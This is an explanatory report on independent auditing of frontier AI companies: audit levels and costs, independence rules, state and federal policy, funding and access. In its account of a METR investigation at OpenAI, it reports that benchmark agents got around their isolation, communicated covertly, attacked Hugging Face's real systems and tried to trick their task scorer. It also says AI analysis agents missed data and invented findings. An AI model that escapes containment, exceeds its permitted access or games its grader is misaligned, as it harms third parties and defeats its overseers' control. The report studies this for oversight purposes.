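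The classifier tests resemble a frontier audit even less. Each classifier had five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters, so the largest probes were over a hundred times the size of the model they audited. The language models were of realistic size, but the task used short benchmark replies instead of long agentic tasks.

"Compute" in this experiment refers to training the probe, which has a few thousand parameters and costs almost nothing to train. The expensive part of testing a frontier model is running it, which the experiment counts as data. The finding that a larger probe seldom helps therefore does not imply that auditors can manage with a small testing budget.

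### What an audit of a whole company takes

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier companies. Their cost estimates are, by their own account, very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
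| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, records of computing use, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models, any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Hardware inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

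The paper recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, it described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible. Its contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models and would gain work if companies followed this advice.

Computing is a small part of the cost of a level 1 audit. Running all nine of HAL's agent benchmarks eight times costs about $36,000 per model, or 6 to 12 percent of the estimated total. Much of the rest pays for people, who are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred specialists worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessment. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. A full audit needs experts in AI evaluation, security and governance,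 and sometimes in biology or chemistry, so Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors. They expect automation to reduce costs, but warn that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing as models become more dangerous.

The independence rules come largely from financial auditing. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and their pay should not depend on what they find. They should keep audits separate from consulting and wait before changing jobs between a developer and an auditor. Enron is an example of the risk of combining auditing and consulting. It paid its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron collapsed. Auditors should also avoid relying on one client for much of their income. In finance the usual limit is 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, which would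 be hard to meet with so few frontier developers.

### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how these needs interact. In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of them attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to trick the program that scored their tasks.

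Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they give?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute?

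OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

The investigators could not query the internal model that ran about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The company could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the removals disclosed in the report.

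Better access improved the investigation. During the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators reported gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set. This brought the total to about 1,300 and led to substantial revisions. An investigator with ample computing power but no right to those files would have had to rely on the smaller sample or on OpenAI's own account.

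The investigators also needed computing power, and used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits, or some $22,000 for each person-day on site. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and only AI agents could read them all in time. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, reading the whole set once would take about 2.7 hours at the original limit and 16 minutes at the final one. Cheaper model use would make this kind of investigation affordable for groups without free credits.

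But the AI agents were poor investigators. They missed data, invented differences between datasets and often accepted the attackers' view of their own behaviour. They also wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but could not rule this out.

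### Who has to accept an audit

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement of the US state laws. Under its SB 315, large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's SB 53 relies on companies' own reports, and its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

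Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have independent outside evaluations unless they cannot find qualified assessors. Only a few hundred specialists are available, so this exception could excuse many signatories. Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026.

The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board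 oversees all of this. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. He also said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require audits of frontier companies. Nolan (2026) reports that its co-sponsor Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public view. The government's existing framework for evaluating advanced models is voluntary, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. Outsiders therefore could not judge how demanding its tests are.

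### Who pays and who can refuse

Philanthropists and developers pay for most outside assessment today. METR took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The credits it used at OpenAI were worth less than 1 percent of that, so it could have paid for them. But only OpenAI could provide the transcripts, raise the rate limit and switch off the filters that at first interfered with the analysis of hacking.

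This dependence can influence an auditor even when the developer doesn't pay the auditor. METR admits that the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The disclosure is to their credit, but independence rules are supposed to prevent this kind of pressure.

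Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could pay auditors instead. They do not choose between these because there is little evidence on how well each works. None of these funding sources would give auditors access unless they also had a legal right to it. The paper proposes one remedy that needs no new funding. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

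Embedded evaluators can see more than other auditors because they have access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, since the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models. Apollo Research has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the July attack supports its point about timing.

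Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this kind of access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

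Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Publishing detailed evidence would let others check whether those ties had biased its work. Anthropic's power to withdraw access is harder to fix. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

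Government institutes have public funding and less reason to please a developer, but they too can lack the power to make developers submit their models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also works through voluntary agreements.

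Publicly funded computing would help most with open-weight models, because any auditor can have white-box access to them without the developer's permission. All four language models in the lie-detection experiment were open-weight. Public machines could also let investigators analyse evidence with a model that the audited company did not make. At $2 per chip-hour, renting five servers large enough to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $12,000 for six days, although they would process the transcripts far more slowly than OpenAI's systems did. The audited company would still have to let confidential transcripts leave its premises or allow the servers in.

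Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, may eventually let an auditor test a closed model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the British institute have tried the method on Nvidia H100s, but as of January 2026 they had used it only with small systems that were not in commercial use.
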